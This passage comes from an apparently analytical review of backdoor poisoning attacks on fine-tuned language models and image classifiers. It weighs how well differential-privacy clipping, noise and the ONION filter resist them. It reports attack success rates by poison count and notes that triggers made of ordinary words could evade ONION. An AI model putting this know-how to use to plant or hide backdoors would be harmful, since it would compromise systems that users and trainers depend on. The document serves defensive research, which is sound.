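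The larger attacks confirm that the ASR does not follow kε, as it would if the group-privacy bound explained it. With 673 poisoned sentences and ε = 1, kε is only slightly larger than with 67 sentences and ε = 8, but the ASR was 50.2% instead of 3.6%. At 673 sentences, the difference in ASR between the two privacy budgets is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. The slightly lower ASR at ε = 1 with few poisoned sentences may not reflect extra protection either. That model got about 10% of ordinary sentences wrong but gave the target label to only 2% of triggered ones, so it was probably biased towards the other label.

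Waheed and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that clipping and noise can suppress a few dozen outliers but not thousands of sentences that push the weights in the same direction. They did not test clipping without noise, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The same study tested ONION, a defence that removes out-of-place words from the training data and from new inputs. ONION kept the ASR between about 7% and 8% at every poison count, including 3,367, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. But it would be much less likely to catch a trigger made of ordinary words.

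Waheed and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so both the number and the fraction of poisoned examples rise down the table. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered far more than the fraction in ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Clipping might change this by making it harder for a few poisoned examples to outweigh many clean ones. Nobody seems to have tested that, or to have published a similar test on a text-generating model fine-tuned with differential privacy.

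### What carries over to image classifiers

Ordinary DP-SGD protects single images, so the client-level guarantee does not apply to an image classifier that one party trains with it. A trainer who knows who supplied each image could instead clip each contributor's total gradient, and k would then count contributors. This could help a company that collects photographs from verified customers, but not one that gathers images from the open web, where an attacker can publish under any number of names. Neither Razmi and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tried clipping by contributor.

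The success of clipping in federated learning is also weak evidence that it would work in central training. Part of that success comes from undoing the attacker's scaling of its own update, which someone who only supplies images can't do. But an image poisoner also can't skip the clipping or the noise, because the trainer applies both. The failure of client-side noise when malicious clients don't add it therefore doesn't show that DP-SGD would fail on a central server.

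The text results carry over better because the attackers could only change training data and the trainer ran the defence as specified. Both the text and image results show that clipping can stop a backdoor even without meaningful privacy, and that protection weakens as the attacker adds poison. However, they do not support a common threshold. Razmi and colleagues held the ASR to 1% at ε = 2 with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. The language model had an ASR of about 50% at the same poisoned fraction, even at the stricter ε = 1. This may be because the same rare word produces more similar gradients than a patch on varied photographs, but the tasks and models differ too much to tell.
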